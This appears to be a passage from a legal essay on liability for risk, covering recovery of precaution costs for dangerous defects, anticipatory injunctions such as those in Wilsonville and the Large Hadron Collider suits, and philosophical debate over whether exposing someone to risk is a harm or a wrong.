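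Lord Keith reasoned that an article with a dangerous defect is hard to distinguish from one that is merely useless. Once the buyer knows of the danger, he can repair the article or throw it away, and either way he loses only money. Lord Bridge suggested an exception for a building so close to a boundary that it endangers neighbouring land. The title of Simmons & Simmons' *The Murphy rule stands; there is no exemption* indicates that his suggestion has not survived.

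The Supreme Court of Canada chose a different rule five years later in *Winnipeg Condominium Corp. No. 36 v. Bird Construction Co. et al* (1995). In 1989 a storey-high section of stone cladding had fallen from the ninth floor of an apartment building in Winnipeg. Nobody was hurt, but the owners had to replace all the cladding for over 1.5 million Canadian dollars. They had no contract with the builder because they had bought the building from its first owner. Justice La Forest held that they could recover the reasonable cost of removing a "real and substantial danger" if they proved negligence at trial. The builder would have been liable if the cladding had killed a passer-by, so he thought it should also be liable for the cost of preventing that. He rejected Lord Keith's argument because few people can simply discard their home.

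La Forest's rule is preferable for dangerous buildings. Under *Murphy*, a builder is better off if the owner finds the defect and pays to repair it than if a wall falls on somebody. However, the Canadian rule requires courts to decide how dangerous a defect must be, and Clyde & Co's *Court confirms no claim against consultant for non-dangerous defects* (2017) notes that few cases help with this. In the case it describes, the owners' delay in making repairs counted against them. In another case, the Nova Scotia Court of Appeal upheld an award of $553,327 for replacing or repairing roof or floor joists with dangerous welding defects.

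### The limits in *Maple Leaf*

The Supreme Court of Canada restricted the rule in *1688782 Ontario Inc. v. Maple Leaf Foods Inc* (2020). Maple Leaf had recalled ready-to-eat meat in 2008 after an outbreak of listeria, a dangerous food-borne bacterium, at one of its factories. Restaurants in the Mr. Sub sandwich chain, which had to buy this meat from Maple Leaf, ran short for six to eight weeks. They sued for lost sales, profits and goodwill, but the court ruled against them by five votes to four.

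Justices Brown and Martin, writing for the majority, limited recovery in four ways:

- The defect must pose an imminent danger to the claimant's own person or property. The meat endangered customers, not the restaurants.
- The claimant can recover the cost of removing the danger, but not lost profits or the cost of improving a merely shoddy product.
- If she can reasonably throw the product away, she can recover only the cost of disposal.
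- She and the defendant must have a sufficiently close relationship.

Few consumer products will meet the third condition, but one product that did was a pipeline made with resin that the supplier knew tended to crack. More than half of its 3,000 miles lay underground, gas was escaping, and there had already been an explosion. The owners could not make the pipeline safe by abandoning it.

The majority said that nobody has a right to be free from the mere prospect of damage. They reconciled this with *Winnipeg Condominium* by treating an owner who must spend money to escape danger as if she had already suffered an injury to her rights. This reasoning is nearly circular, because the injury is the cost of avoiding an injury. It also means that an owner who cannot afford the repairs has no claim, even though she is still in danger. La Forest's simpler argument, that a builder who must pay for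 an accident should also pay to prevent it, is easier to defend.

The dissenting judges would have made Maple Leaf pay for the direct losses the restaurants suffered while the meat was dangerous. They thought the restaurants depended on Maple Leaf and had no realistic chance of protecting themselves by contract. Their argument concerned lost business, however, not the cost of precautions.

### Repairing buildings that someone else owns

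A fire at Grenfell Tower in London killed 72 people in June 2017 and led developers to inspect other high-rise buildings. In 2019 the developer BDW found defects in the structural designs that the engineering firm URS had done for two groups of residential blocks. BDW repaired the blocks in 2020 and 2021, although it no longer owned them, no resident had made a claim, and the time limit for claims had passed. It sued URS for the cost.

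URS argued that the law does not compensate voluntary spending, but all seven justices rejected this as a general rule, according to the UK Supreme Court's *Press Summary of URS Corporation Ltd v BDW Trading Ltd* (2025). Voluntariness may still be relevant to whether the defendant caused the loss and whether the spending was reasonable, but a trial court must decide both on the facts. The justices also saw a strong case that BDW had no real choice, because the residents might be injured or killed.

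*Reassurance for developers*, a note by the law firm Kennedys, lists other pressures on BDW to act, including moral pressure and damage to its reputation. BDW was also still legally liable for the repairs, even though residents could no longer enforce that liability. This is similar to the Fourth Circuit's reasoning about the forest fire, but BDW was protecting other people's homes, while the Forest Service was protecting the government's own land.

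The decision does not overturn *Murphy v Brentwood District Council*, in which the Law Lords accepted that professionals can owe their clients a duty to avoid causing them financial loss. URS owed BDW such a duty because it had promised its professional services by contract. Talbot and Goodier (2025), in *Supreme Court resolves key construction and professional negligence issues*, note that the justices still classified the cost of repairing defective premises as purely financial. A stranger who repaired the blocks would therefore have had no negligence claim against URS. But 39 Essex Chambers' *The Supreme Court addresses recoverability of ‘voluntarily’ incurred loss in negligence* (2025) is right that the ruling on voluntary spending matters outside construction, since defendants could argue that anyone who takes precautions early has spent the money voluntarily.

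BDW could also claim *contribution*, which lets a wrongdoer that has paid for harm recover part of the money from another wrongdoer. The justices held that repairing the homes counted as paying the residents, so BDW did not have to wait for a judgment or a settlement before claiming.

### Statutes that charge for prevention

Legislation often gives home buyers a remedy that *Murphy* would deny them. In Britain, the Defective Premises Act 1972 lets people who order or buy a home sue developers and engineers who fail to build it properly. In 2022, Parliament extended the time limit from 6 to 30 years for claims that had already arisen.

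In the United States, the Superfund law of 1980 makes polluters and many owners of contaminated sites pay *response costs*, the cost of cleaning up or containing hazardous substances. They can be liable even if a release is only threatened, and the claimant does not usually have to prove carelessness. The federal government, states and Native American tribes can recover their costs unless the defendant shows that the work was inconsistent with the national clean-up plan. Private parties and cities can also recover costs, but they must prove that these were necessary and consistent with the plan. The statute does not compensate for personal injury, and federal appeals courts have refused to treat long-term medical monitoring as a response cost.

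The European Union's Environmental Liability Directive of 2004 covers damage to protected wildlife, water and land. If a business creates an imminent threat of such damage, it must take preventive measures at once. A public authority can order it to act, or do the work itself and charge the business. Strict liability applies to listed hazardous activities, such as running a chemical plant. The business can avoid the cost if a third party caused the threat despite appropriate safety measures. Individuals can ask the authority to act but cannot claim compensation under the directive.

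Public bodies need such statutes because American courts often refuse to let them recover the cost of ordinary emergency services in tort. In 1983 a federal appeals court rejected a claim by Flagstaff, Arizona, for its emergency costs after a railway accident, reasoning that taxpayers normally fund such services. The Forest Service had a stronger claim because it was protecting government property.

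### A $2 million precaution

Suppose a chemical plant carelessly stores explosive solvent next to a warehouse. There is a 10% chance of an explosion that would cost the warehouse owner $50 million, so her expected loss is $5 million. She can remove the danger by building a blast wall for $2 million, and only she is able to build it. Her decision depends on what she can recover:

| What the law lets her recover | Cost to her if she builds | Expected cost to her if she waits | Expected cost to the plant |
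|---|---|---|---|
| Full damages for an explosion, nothing for the wall | $2 million | $0 | $5 million, because she waits |
| Nothing for the wall, and nothing for an explosion she could have prevented | $2 million | $5 million | $0, because she builds |
| The cost of the wall, but nothing for an explosion she could have prevented | $0 | $5 million | $2 million, because she builds |

A strict duty to mitigate is therefore enough to get the wall built, but the owner has to pay for it. The plant would have no financial reason to store the solvent safely, even if it could do so for $1.5 million. Section 919, on the broad reading, makes the plant liable for the $2 million wall, so safe storage would be cheaper. Liability for the wall also helps when the plant has little money, because a plant with assets of only $10 million could pay for the wall but not for the explosion.

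Bublick worries that people who expect someone else to pay will take too many precautions. She notes that many dangers never materialize, and a fire may go out before it reaches the next property. The reasonableness requirement partly addresses this concern. The $2 million wall is worth building if the chance of a $50 million loss from an explosion is above 4%. If the owner spends $4 million on a grander wall that does the same job, she should recover only $2 million. The owner also has to pay first and persuade a court later, which gives her a reason to be careful.

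A court needs less precise evidence here than it would to award proportional damages. Experts who put the risk at 7% and 13% would differ by $3 million on its value, but both would approve the wall. The evidence matters much more when the probability is close to 4%. The court should also judge the risk as it appeared when she built the wall, since nine times out of ten there would have been no explosion even without the wall.

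Bublick also suggests leaving some of these losses to insurance. But the wall is cheaper for everyone except the plant, because insuring the warehouse at a fair price would cost the owner at least $5 million and would not prevent the explosion.

Deciding what is reasonable is harder when many people face one danger. Suppose the $50 million loss would fall equally on 50 owners, and each can protect her own building for $60,000. Each owner acts reasonably if she spends that much, because her expected loss is $100,000. Together they spend $3 million, although one wall around the solvent would protect everybody for $2 million. Owners who duplicate each other's precautions may even spend more than the expected loss. If three owners each pay for a $2 million wall that would protect the whole area, they spend $6 million to avoid an expected loss of $5 million. A court could refuse to award the cost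 of a wall to an owner who knew that another was being built, but it would be unfair to penalize an owner who could not have known.

When a threat is general, it is hard to charge the cost of a precaution to one wrongdoer, because the precaution may guard against many. Nolan gives the example of a householder who buys locks because burglary is common and cannot charge the cost to a particular burglar. A bank that strengthened its computers against attacks using AI would have similar trouble charging one developer.

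A public authority can avoid duplication by choosing one precaution and recovering its cost, as Superfund and the European directive allow. Private owners would first have to agree on one. Even then, the cheapest precaution might be to move the solvent, and they have no right to enter the plant to do it.

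## Can a court stop a dangerous activity before it does harm?

The warehouse owners can ask a court for an injunction ordering the plant to move the solvent. The claimant gets no money from an injunction, but it can prevent the harm. A defendant who disobeys is in contempt of court and risks a fine or prison. English lawyers call a request for an injunction before any harm has occurred a *quia timet* action (Latin for "because he fears").

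An injunction is only a remedy, so the claimant must also identify a legal right that the defendant is about to violate, as the Bio-Lab residents in Georgia found. When the danger comes from someone else's land, that right usually arises under nuisance law.

### Private and public nuisance

A *private nuisance* disturbs someone's rights in land, such as fumes that make a garden unusable. A *public nuisance* harms the safety, health or morals of the public, or causes it substantial annoyance or inconvenience. Lawyers call a nuisance that has not yet happened *anticipatory* or *prospective*.

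Public authorities can sue over a public nuisance on everyone's behalf. A private person usually needs a *special injury*, a harm different in kind from what the general public suffers. In 1939 Oregon's Supreme Court let commercial fishermen sue a city and two factories over waste that killed fish and rotted their nets, because most citizens never fished the river. In 2018 Arizona's Supreme Court rejected the Hopi Tribe's claim over a ski resort making snow from treated wastewater on a sacred mountain, holding that damage to public land with religious significance was not a special injury.

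This rule is awkward for very large dangers because the more people a danger threatens, the harder it is for any one of them to show an injury the others do not share.

### What the claimant must prove

A court asked to prevent a future harm generally considers four things:

- how probable the harm is
- whether it is imminent
- whether it would be irreparable
- whether damages would be an adequate remedy

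The last two overlap, since a harm is usually irreparable because money cannot put it right.

In the classic English case, *Fletcher v. Bealey* (1885), a manufacturer of fine paper drew water from the River Irwell. About a mile and a half upstream, alkali makers were piling up 1,000 tons of chemical waste a month, and the manufacturer feared that liquid from the heap would eventually seep into the river and ruin his paper. Pearson, the judge, held that a claimant who has not yet suffered damage must prove that the danger is imminent and that the damage would be very substantial. He was inclined to require irreparable damage too. Unless the danger was so imminent that nobody could doubt it, the claimant had to show that he could not protect himself later.

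Pearson dismissed the claim because the alkali makers could, with care, keep the liquid out of the river, and somebody might find a way to make it harmless before it flowed. The paper maker could sue again if the danger became imminent. That is reasonable for a heap that leaks slowly, because he could test the water and return to court, but it would not help against a danger that gives no warning.

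Later English judges have phrased the test in different ways. In *Graigola Merthyr Co Ltd v Swansea Corporation* (1928), the court called its task "protective justice" and cited an older formula that required an "extreme probability of irreparable injury". Russell (1974), in *Hooper v Rogers*, thought no fixed degree of probability was necessary and courts should aim at justice between the parties. Landmark Chambers, a group of barristers, describes a more recent test with two questions. The first is whether there is a strong probability that the defendant will violate the claimant's rights. The second is whether the harm would be so grave and irreparable that damages would be inadequate even if a court stepped in as soon as the violation began. In *London Borough of Islington v Elliott and Another*, a dispute over tree roots, Patten (2012) justified a strict approach by pointing out that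 preventive orders interfere with the defendant's rights and property.

### A licensed landfill above a coal mine

The best-known American case is *Village of Wilsonville v. SCA Services* (1981). SCA ran a 130-acre landfill for toxic chemicals in and beside an Illinois village. Its trenches held PCBs, cyanide, arsenic, mercury and pesticides, mostly in steel drums. The landfill was lawful, since the state's environmental agency had licensed it and issued 185 permits for particular deliveries. The village, the county, a farmers' organization and the state's Attorney General sued to close it.

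The site lay above a coal mine that had closed in 1954, and the ground was already sinking half a mile away. A mining expert poured green dye into a crack there, and within 25 minutes it had seeped into a trench ten feet away. Tests by the company's own experts showed that the soil under the landfill was too permeable to meet a standard the state had since adopted. Two scientists testified that the chemicals could mix and cause fires, explosions or poisonous gas, but neither said this was certain. The company's experts thought such reactions were impossible and expected any sinking to be shallow and repairable.

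The Illinois Supreme Court upheld an order to close the landfill and dig up everything in it. The judges accepted that a merely possible harm is not enough, but found it "highly probable" that the site would cause a substantial injury. They listed several ways the waste could escape, including explosion, seepage, sinking ground and trenches that filled with rainwater and overflowed. Together, several routes can make a harm probable even if no single route is probable. If four independent routes each had a 30% chance of letting waste escape, the probability of at least one escape would be 76%.

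The permits did not protect the company because the state had relied on the company's inaccurate data when issuing them. The judges agreed that the landfill was useful, since the waste had to go somewhere, but they gave more weight to the residents, who had been there first.

*Wilsonville* is weaker authority for stopping a pure risk than it seems. Residents had complained of dust and smells that burned their eyes, and trucks had spilled toxic liquid on the main street. On appeal, the company did not dispute that these problems were already interfering with people's property. The judges could therefore say that the nuisance already existed, even though the worst damage had yet to happen.

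### Does a graver harm lower the probability required?

Two years earlier, the Illinois Appellate Court had upheld the same order on a broader ground. It accepted that the chemicals might not escape but thought an injunction was justified because the result "would likely be catastrophic if it did occur". It relied on the Restatement (Second) of Torts, under which courts should consider the seriousness and imminence of a threat together, so that the more serious the harm, the less excuse a court has for dismissing it as remote. In the Illinois Supreme Court, Justice Ryan agreed with the result but wrote separately to support this view. He thought some harms were so devastating that a court should prevent them even if they were uncertain.

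This approach is better than a fixed threshold because it weighs the cost of a precaution against the expected loss, as the economists' test for negligence does. If moving the solvent costs $1.5 million and an explosion would cost $50 million, the order is worthwhile once the probability of an explosion exceeds 3%. For a $500 million explosion, the order is worthwhile above 0.3%. A judge who required harm to be "highly probable" would refuse the order even at a 10% chance of the $50 million explosion, when the expected loss is $5 million.

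American courts use a related sliding scale for temporary orders, in which strong evidence of irreparable harm can make up for a weaker case on the law. Wiese (2022), in *Equity & the Environment*, recommends this scale for environmental cases in which one side wants to suspend a ruling during an appeal. The scale concerns the claimant's chance of winning, whereas the Restatement's comment concerns the chance that the harm will happen.

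The problem with any sliding scale is that a claimant can always describe a bigger catastrophe, and if the imagined harm is large enough, even a negligible probability would justify an injunction. Two men made roughly this kind of claim when they asked a court in Hawaii to stop an activity that they said could destroy the Earth.

### The suits against the Large Hadron Collider

The Large Hadron Collider is a 27-kilometre ring of superconducting magnets under the border between France and Switzerland. It belongs to CERN, a European research organization, and makes beams of subatomic particles collide so that physicists can study the results. In March 2008, shortly before it was due to start, Luis Sancho and Walter Wagner sued CERN and several American bodies to stop it. They described three possible disasters:

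- a *strangelet*, a hypothetical form of matter, might convert the whole planet into more of itself
- a microscopic black hole might swallow the Earth
- a *magnetic monopole*, a hypothetical particle with only one magnetic pole, might start a runaway reaction

The scientific evidence against them was strong. CERN's safety group concluded that there was "no basis for any concerns" about new particles or forms of matter. Cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space, have struck the Earth and the stars for billions of years, often with more energy than the collider can produce. Most physicists also expected any microscopic black hole to evaporate at once. White dwarfs and neutron stars are dense enough to stop even a fast black hole made by a cosmic ray, and old stars of both kinds still exist. Their survival answers the possible objection that such a black hole would fly straight through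 the Earth, while one made in the collider might be slow enough to stay.

Three physicists, including the Nobel laureates Sheldon Glashow and Frank Wilczek, filed a brief in Hawaii. The Atlantic Legal Foundation (2009), which represented physicists on appeal, said Wagner's side had misread that brief as supporting its case.

The courts never decided whether the collider was safe. The case could rest only on an American statute that requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of "major Federal actions". In *Sancho v. U.S. Department of Energy et al* (2008), the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii held that the collider was not a major federal action. The United States had contributed $531 million of the $5.84 billion construction cost, or about 9%, and had helped build 38 of some 1,890 magnets. It had no vote on CERN's council. Judge Helen Gillmor also rejected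 an argument based on the European "precautionary principle", which was not part of American law. She therefore had no jurisdiction, and she wrote that Congress had not passed the statute to bring this scientific debate into court.

According to Legal Planet's *Can NEPA save the world?* (2009), the collider ran for nine days in September 2008 before breaking down. Gillmor ruled later that month.

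In *Luis Sancho, et al v. US Department of Energy, et al* (2010), the Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal on the different ground that Wagner lacked standing, because a speculative fear of future harm is not an injury. Even if it were, the American government had not caused it and could not remedy it, since CERN controlled the collider. Wagner had never properly served CERN with the lawsuit, so no order would have bound it. The ruling is not a precedent, and by the time the judges issued it, the collider had been producing record-breaking collisions for months.

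According to Tan, an editor at a technology law journal, the government had also argued that Sancho's injury was not personal to him because he could be injured only if the whole world were destroyed. This is the problem of special injury in its most extreme form. An official might be able to sue for the public in the right court, but here the government was a defendant.

In Germany, a citizen tried to make the federal government use its influence as a member of CERN to stop its collider experiments. The Federal Constitutional Court refused to take up her complaint in February 2010. It held that she had not coherently explained how the collider could destroy the Earth, and that a general distrust of physics was not enough. The court required such an explanation however large the feared disaster was.

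### How should a judge assess a doomsday claim?

In *The Black Hole Case*, Johnson (2009) expected no lawsuit over CERN's collider to get past the jurisdictional obstacles. CERN is immune from legal process in France and Switzerland, where the collider is located. He wrote partly for later cases, which he said might involve climate change, genetic engineering, nanotechnology or artificially intelligent machines.

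Johnson argues that the usual tests fail when the alleged harm is the end of the world. One test weighs cost against expected loss. Valuing each of the roughly 6.7 billion people then alive at $10 million gives a loss of $67 quadrillion, so a risk of about one in 11 million would justify scrapping a $5.84 billion machine, even before counting future generations. If the loss is infinite, any probability above zero would justify it. No trial could establish whether a risk was one in a million or one in a billion.

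Expert evidence does not easily solve the problem. Almost every physicist qualified to testify has a career to protect or is afraid of the experiment, and about half the world's particle physicists come to CERN for their research. A judge cannot check their equations. Johnson therefore proposes that she examine how they reached their conclusion, by asking about four possible sources of error:

- defects in the underlying theory
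- mistakes in the scientific work
- credulity or neglect among the people responsible for safety
- bias and outside influence

The first two matter even when the experts are honest. Suppose a safety study estimates the risk of disaster at one in a billion, but one in 10,000 such studies contains a serious mistake that hides a true risk of one in 1,000. The chance of such a mistake alone adds a risk of one in 10 million, 100 times the published figure.

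Judges are well suited to asking Johnson's questions because they assess witnesses' motives and carelessness all the time. But the answers help a judge decide how far to trust an assurance of safety, and a weak assurance does not prove a danger. Every large laboratory has money and careers at stake, so if bias alone were sufficient grounds, a court could stop any of them. The German court's requirement is a sensible first step because the claimant must describe a plausible route to the harm before anyone multiplies a tiny probability by an enormous loss. The villagers of Wilsonville could point to sinking ground and leaking drums, whereas Sancho and Wagner had only disputed theories, and the survival of the stars was evidence against those theories.

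### What a mistaken order costs

An injunction can protect people whom damages would not help. It works even if the defendant could never pay for the disaster, nobody could later prove its cause, or nobody would be left to sue, as would have been the case if the collider had destroyed the Earth. An injunction matters most when the harm is death. Keating points out that negligence law relies on damages to make people careful but does not try to put a full price on a death caused by carelessness.

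An order based on a mistaken fear deprives the public of a useful activity. In 1970, New York's highest court let a cement plant near Albany keep running if it paid its neighbours permanent damages for the nuisance caused by its dust and vibrations. The plant had cost more than $45 million and employed over 300 people, while a trial judge had put the neighbours' permanent losses at $185,000 in total. A dissenting judge objected that the ruling licensed a continuing wrong and left the company no reason to reduce the dust. His objection would be much stronger if the plant had threatened lives, because damages could not compensate neighbours killed in an explosion.

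An injunction can also create dangers. In *Wilsonville*, the federal Environmental Protection Agency warned that digging up the drums could break them and cause fires or explosions, and suggested sealing the site and pumping out any contaminated water instead. The judges found it ironic that the agency feared some of the same hazards as the villagers. But if the drums could explode whether they were dug up or left in place, the court needed to compare the two risks, so its case for emptying the landfill was weaker than its case for closing it.

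Courts can reduce these costs by issuing narrower orders. In 1975 a federal appeals court lifted an order closing a noisy car shredder in Indianapolis and gave its owner time to fix the problems. American federal courts also usually require a claimant seeking a temporary injunction to post security, which compensates the defendant if the order turns out to be wrong. This discourages frivolous requests, but it also shuts out people who cannot afford it. Two private citizens could hardly have covered the cost of delaying a $5.84 billion machine.

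A temporary order is easier to justify than a permanent one because a court can lift the order later but cannot undo a catastrophe. The delay is useful only if someone learns more about the risk in the meantime. In Wilsonville, engineers could have spent another year measuring the soil. At CERN, a year's delay might have produced a better safety report, but only running the collider could have shown directly what it would do.

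## Is exposing someone to risk a wrong or a harm in itself?

Suppose a man fits a gas boiler carelessly. Gas leaks into the flat above, where a woman is asleep, and there is a 10% chance that a spark will ignite it and kill her. No spark comes, the gas clears before morning, and she never learns of the danger. She spent nothing, felt no fear and needs no medical monitoring. An injunction would be pointless because the risk is over.

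Tort theorists ask separately whether a risk harmed the person exposed to it, by making her worse off, and whether whoever imposed it wronged her. A person can be wronged without being made worse off, as when someone trespasses on her land without damaging it. Several defenders of liability for risk therefore hold, consistently, that imposing a risk on someone can wrong her without harming her.

### Was the sleeper worse off?

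Writers on both sides use the philosopher Joel Feinberg's definition of harm as a setback to a person's interests. They disagree about whether a risk can be such a setback.

Claire Finkelstein argued in *Is Risk a Harm?* (2003) that exposing someone to risk can be a harm in itself. In an example that Scheuerman quotes, an airline neglects its planes, and one of the two engines on a plane fails in midflight. The passengers find out only after they have landed safely. Finkelstein thinks they were still worse off than people who flew on a sound plane. She compares their situation to having a friend buy you a lottery ticket. You would feel grateful even if you heard about the ticket after it had lost, which suggests that the chance of winning was itself a benefit. If so, a chance of dying should be a harm.

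Scheuerman replies that the passengers left the plane in the same physical condition as anyone else. At most, their mood suffered when they heard the news, and some probably felt relieved. The lottery example can also be explained more simply by people's gratitude for a friend's kindness even when it achieves nothing.

Finkelstein's comparison with a lottery ticket works better before the draw, when the owner can still sell the ticket, than after it, when a losing ticket is worthless. Similarly, people will pay to remove a risk they still face, but nobody would pay to remove one that has already ended. Her argument is therefore stronger for a worker with asbestos fibres in his lungs than for the sleeper or the airline passengers.

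Stephen Perry, a legal philosopher (not the Ronen Perry who writes with Adar), raises an objection that also applies to the asbestos worker. The fibres will either give this worker cancer or not. A doctor who knew everything about his body could say which, without mentioning risk. Perry concludes that the supposed loss is really a description of our ignorance, which cannot make the worker worse off.

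Perry makes an exception for events that nothing determines in advance, such as the moment when a uranium atom decays. He accepts that exposing someone to the risk of such an event might be a distinct kind of damage. Scheuerman agrees with him that what happens in the human body has definite causes, so she sees little use for the exception. But it may apply to radiation, since it is a matter of chance whether a particular atom decays while a person is close to it. A court that followed Perry strictly might have to treat radiation and asbestos differently, although people exposed to either have the same reasons to want compensation.

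A second objection is that a probability describes a group, and everyone belongs to many groups. Statisticians call the group they choose the *reference class*. Suppose investigators have records of 1,000 leaks like the sleeper's, and that her window was open:

| Reference class | Leaks | Explosions | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| All leaks of this kind | 1,000 | 100 | 10% |
| Leaks with a window closed | 600 | 96 | 16% |
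| Leaks with a window open | 400 | 4 | 1% |
| Leaks with no spark | 900 | 0 | 0% |

Her risk was 10%, 1% or zero, depending on whether the investigators count all leaks, leaks with an open window or leaks with no spark. All three figures are correct, so none is simply a fact about her. Matthew Adler, whom Scheuerman quotes, similarly argues that a high rate of early death in a group does not change the life of a given member.

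This objection also seems to threaten ordinary negligence law, because courts use probabilities to decide whether a defendant was careless. Heidi Hurd has argued that risks are only calculations about the future, so creating one cannot be the "bad act" that liability requires. Adar and Perry answer that courts already demand evidence of an objective threat before they call anyone negligent. A court can also choose the reference class by asking what a careful fitter would have known about boilers and windows. This is a fair way to judge the fitter, who had to act on what he could know, but a poor way to describe the sleeper's condition, which did not depend on the fitter's knowledge.

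The objections therefore weaken the idea that risk is a harm much more than the idea that creating risk is wrongful. Adar and Perry themselves call the claim that risk alone can be harm "highly dubious". Scheuerman reports that Handfield and Pisciotta also accept that risk is not harm, even though they defend liability for creating it.

### Theories on which the fitter wronged her

If the fitter had entered the woman's kitchen without permission, she could have sued him for trespass even if he had done no harm, but she cannot sue him over a leak that might have killed her. There are several moral theories about what was wrong with exposing her to that risk.

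George Fletcher's 1972 account concerns *non-reciprocal risk*, which one person imposes on another without facing a similar risk in return. Two careful drivers who pass each other impose roughly equal risks, so neither can complain. A pilot flying over a farm endangers the farmer, who does not endanger the pilot. If a careful driver creates a one-in-a-million chance of killing an oncoming motorist, and a drunk driver creates a 20-in-a-million chance, then when the two meet, the careful driver bears 19 in a million more risk than she imposes.

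Fletcher used this idea to explain who should pay for injuries, not to let uninjured people sue. Adar and Perry argue that it also supports claims by uninjured people, because the unfairness exists as soon as the drunk starts driving. But the idea does not match ordinary judgments about carelessness. Two equally drunk drivers on an otherwise empty road impose equal risks on each other, so on this theory neither wrongs the other, yet most people would say that both behaved badly.

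John Oberdiek explains the wrong as a loss of autonomy, a person's ability to choose among acceptable options. If somebody buries mines in half of a meadow, a walker who happens to keep to the other half is unhurt, but she has lost safe routes that she was entitled to use. The sleeper also lost the option of a safe night at home. Oberdiek's account does not require the victim to know about the loss, and he thinks drunk driving is wrong even if nobody realizes that the driver is drunk. Adar and Perry add a case in which people do notice the loss. Passengers who refuse to wear masks during a pandemic may make it too dangerous for others to fly.

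Perry's argument about ignorance is also a problem for Oberdiek's account. The mines are really in the ground, but the woman's bed was safe all night if no spark was ever going to come. Oberdiek's account can still cover her if an option counts as safe only when the available evidence indicates that it is. But it is then hard to explain how evidence she never had could reduce her freedom. The theory is more convincing for people who know about a danger and have to arrange their lives around it.

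Christopher Schroeder focuses on the wrongdoer. In his example, a motorist who is late for an appointment drives ten miles an hour over the limit and arrives without hitting anyone. She could control how fast she drove but not whether a child ran into the road. He thinks people should answer for what they can control and predict, so she should owe the same as an equally fast driver who hits somebody. Each would pay the expected cost of the risk into a fund for people injured by the same kind of activity. If the sleeper's life is valued at $5 million, the boiler fitter would owe 10% of that, or $500,000.

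The sleeper would receive nothing under Schroeder's scheme, because the fund pays only the injured. The scheme stops luck from affecting how much wrongdoers pay, but it does not treat exposed people as victims with claims of their own. Adar and Perry find it closer to administrative fines than to tort law, and think it would be extremely expensive to run.

### Why ordinary damages may already pay for the risk

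David McCarthy's theory gives a person exposed to risk a claim to compensation, even without an injury. It holds that everyone has a right that other people not impose risks of harm on them, and that anyone who infringes a right must compensate the person who holds it.

To compensate for a risk, on this view, is to make the exposed person's prospects as good as they would have been without it. Handfield and Pisciotta describe four rules that could do this, of which the last is their own. The examples below concern a loss of $100:

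| Rule | Who pays | Who receives money | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct Payment | Anyone who imposes a risk | Each exposed person | $10 for a 10% risk |
| Natural Lottery | Only someone whose risk causes harm | The injured person | $100 if the loss happens, otherwise nothing |
| Risk Proportionality | Everyone who contributed to the risk, if harm follows | The injured person | $50 each from two people who contributed equally |
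| Hybrid | Anyone who imposes a risk, through a shared pool | Injured people | $10 towards the pool for a 10% risk |

Risk Proportionality suits cases like *Summers v. Tice* (1948), in which two hunters fired carelessly towards a third man and only one of them hit him, but nobody could prove which. Under this rule, each hunter would owe half the damages, even though one of them missed.

Handfield and Pisciotta illustrate the Hybrid rule with ten drivers, each of whom imposes a 5% risk of a $200 injury on each of the other nine. Each driver is liable for nine payments of $10. Together, the ten are liable for $900, which matches the cost of the 4.5 injuries that such risks would produce on average. However, the payments match the cost of injuries only over time. Eight injuries would cost $1,600, which is $700 more than the drivers' payments.

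The Natural Lottery rule is the most surprising because it is nearly the same as existing negligence law. A guarantee of full compensation if harm occurs makes up for the risk in advance, as a free insurance policy would. On this reasoning, the sleeper had received her compensation before she woke. A theory that treats risk as a wrong can therefore support the present-injury rule.

But the guarantee has to be good. Suppose only 40% of people who suffer the $100 loss could prove its cause and find a defendant able to pay. The guarantee is then worth $4 against a risk worth $10, and $6 of the wrong goes uncompensated. The guarantee is often poor for latent disease, and it is worthless to a victim who dies. Handfield and Pisciotta find direct payment most attractive in these cases. Pointing to them gives a clearer account of where the present-injury rule fails than claiming that all risk is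 harm.

A right not to be exposed to any risk would make careful driving wrongful. Handfield and Pisciotta avoid this by counting a risk as imposed only when somebody is careless. In their example, a hang-glider lands in a field where another person is walking. Either could be said to create the danger, and the ordinary duty of care determines which of them imposed the risk. This keeps the theory practical, but the theory then relies on the law it is supposed to explain for its account of wrongdoing.

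### Why other theorists require an injury

Ernest Weinrib thinks the fitter owes the sleeper nothing. He is a leading theorist of *corrective justice*, the view that tort law makes a wrongdoer repair the wrong done to a particular victim. He treats doing harm and suffering it as a single process, so if nobody has suffered, nobody can demand repair. An injury also singles out one person from everyone who faced the same danger and connects her to the defendant.

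Adar and Perry reply that the duty of care already makes this connection, since the fitter owed a duty only to the people his boiler might hurt. That is a good answer for one building, but a weaker one when an activity endangers an entire city, because the duty is then not owed to anyone in particular.

Arthur Ripstein defends the role of luck in liability. Someone who takes an unreasonable risk had a fair chance to avoid liability by being careful, so if things go wrong he has to accept the consequences as his own. If things go well, the people he endangered were lucky too. The luck that spared the fitter a ruinous lawsuit also spared the woman's life. Schroeder is right that this makes liability a bad measure of blameworthiness, but Ripstein can answer that measuring blame is the job of criminal law, which punishes people who shoot and miss.

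John Goldberg and Benjamin Zipursky argue that carelessness breaches no duty until it injures someone. Their view belongs to *civil recourse* theory, according to which tort law gives people who have suffered a legal wrong the power to act against the wrongdoer. On this view, no one has that power if the carelessness injures nobody.

The Supreme Court of Canada adopted this view in *Atlantic Lottery Corp. Inc. v. Babstock* (2020). People who had played video lottery terminals in Newfoundland and Labrador alleged that the machines were deceptive and dangerously addictive. They sought the operator's profits without relying on loss to any individual player. Justice Brown, writing for the majority, held that they had no claim in negligence. He reasoned that people have a right not to suffer damage from an unreasonable risk, but no right to be free of the risk itself. He also saw no reason why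 any one of the many players put at risk should be entitled to the whole profit. The court relied on the same principle later that year in *Maple Leaf*, a case about contaminated meat.

Corrective justice does not by itself settle whether someone should be liable for creating a risk. Jules Coleman thinks it requires wrongdoers to repair the wrongful losses they cause. He would therefore not hold a manufacturer liable for an inadequate warning that the injured user never read, because a better one would have made no difference. Simons argues in *Jules Coleman and Corrective Justice in Tort Law* that the primary duty is to avoid faulty conduct, and that paying for harm is only one possible response to breaching that duty. Others could include an injunction or compensation for creating a risk.

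Simons is persuasive that a wrong can call for different responses. If the fitter wronged the sleeper, he might owe her an apology, or deserve punishment, without owing her money. But Simons's argument gives a court little guidance in choosing among these responses.

### Should negligence law stop requiring harm?

Adar and Perry would make careless conduct a tort as soon as it exposes someone to a foreseeable and unreasonable risk. Harm would still be required for compensation, but not for the right to sue. They defend this on grounds of coherence, fairness and efficiency.

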